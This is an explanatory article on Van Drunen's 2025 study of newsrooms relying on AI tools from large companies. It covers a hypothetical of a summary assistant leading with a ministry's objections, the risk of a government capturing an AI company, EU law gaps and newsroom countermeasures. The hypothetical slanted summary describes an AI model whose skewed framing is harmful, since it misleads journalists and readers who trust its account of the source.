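Broadcasters and newspapers increasingly use AI, and few can afford to build their own. *Safeguarding media freedom from infrastructural reliance on AI companies* (Van Drunen, 2025) describes how they buy tools from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to search documents, summarise text and recommend articles. These tools can influence what a news organisation reports even if its board, owners and income stay the same.

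Suppose a journalist at a well-protected public broadcaster has an hour to cover the auditor's 400-page report on hospital waits and asks an assistant for a summary. If the summary opens with the health ministry's objections, the story may too. Nobody has phoned the editor or threatened the budget, so the broadcaster's safeguards aren't triggered. Other assistants may then find the story in a web search and cite it, and a reader who checks their answers against the story will find that they agree.

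Van Drunen worries more about news organisations losing control over the values built into their AI tools than about deliberate interference. Nobody has shown that a government has influenced a newsroom through its AI tools. But a government that captured an AI company would also gain influence over every newsroom that relied on the company's tools.

Van Drunen identifies three causes of this dependence: newsrooms can't see how the tools work, find it hard to change suppliers, and have far less money than the companies that make them. EU law doesn't yet deal adequately with any of the three, although its general rules on AI and cloud computing could be adapted. Van Drunen prefers making information about how the tools work widely available to giving news organisations a special right to inspect the tools they buy, because somebody would have to decide who counts as a news organisation, and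 a government could take the right away from its critics.

Newsrooms can reduce the risk without waiting for a new law. Bajour, a small news website in Basel, runs Apertus on local machines to prepare political news for its daily newsletter, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). No outside company can suddenly change that copy of the model. A newsroom that prefers a commercial assistant can run the same document through a second assistant from another country and have a journalist read the auditor's own conclusions before publishing.
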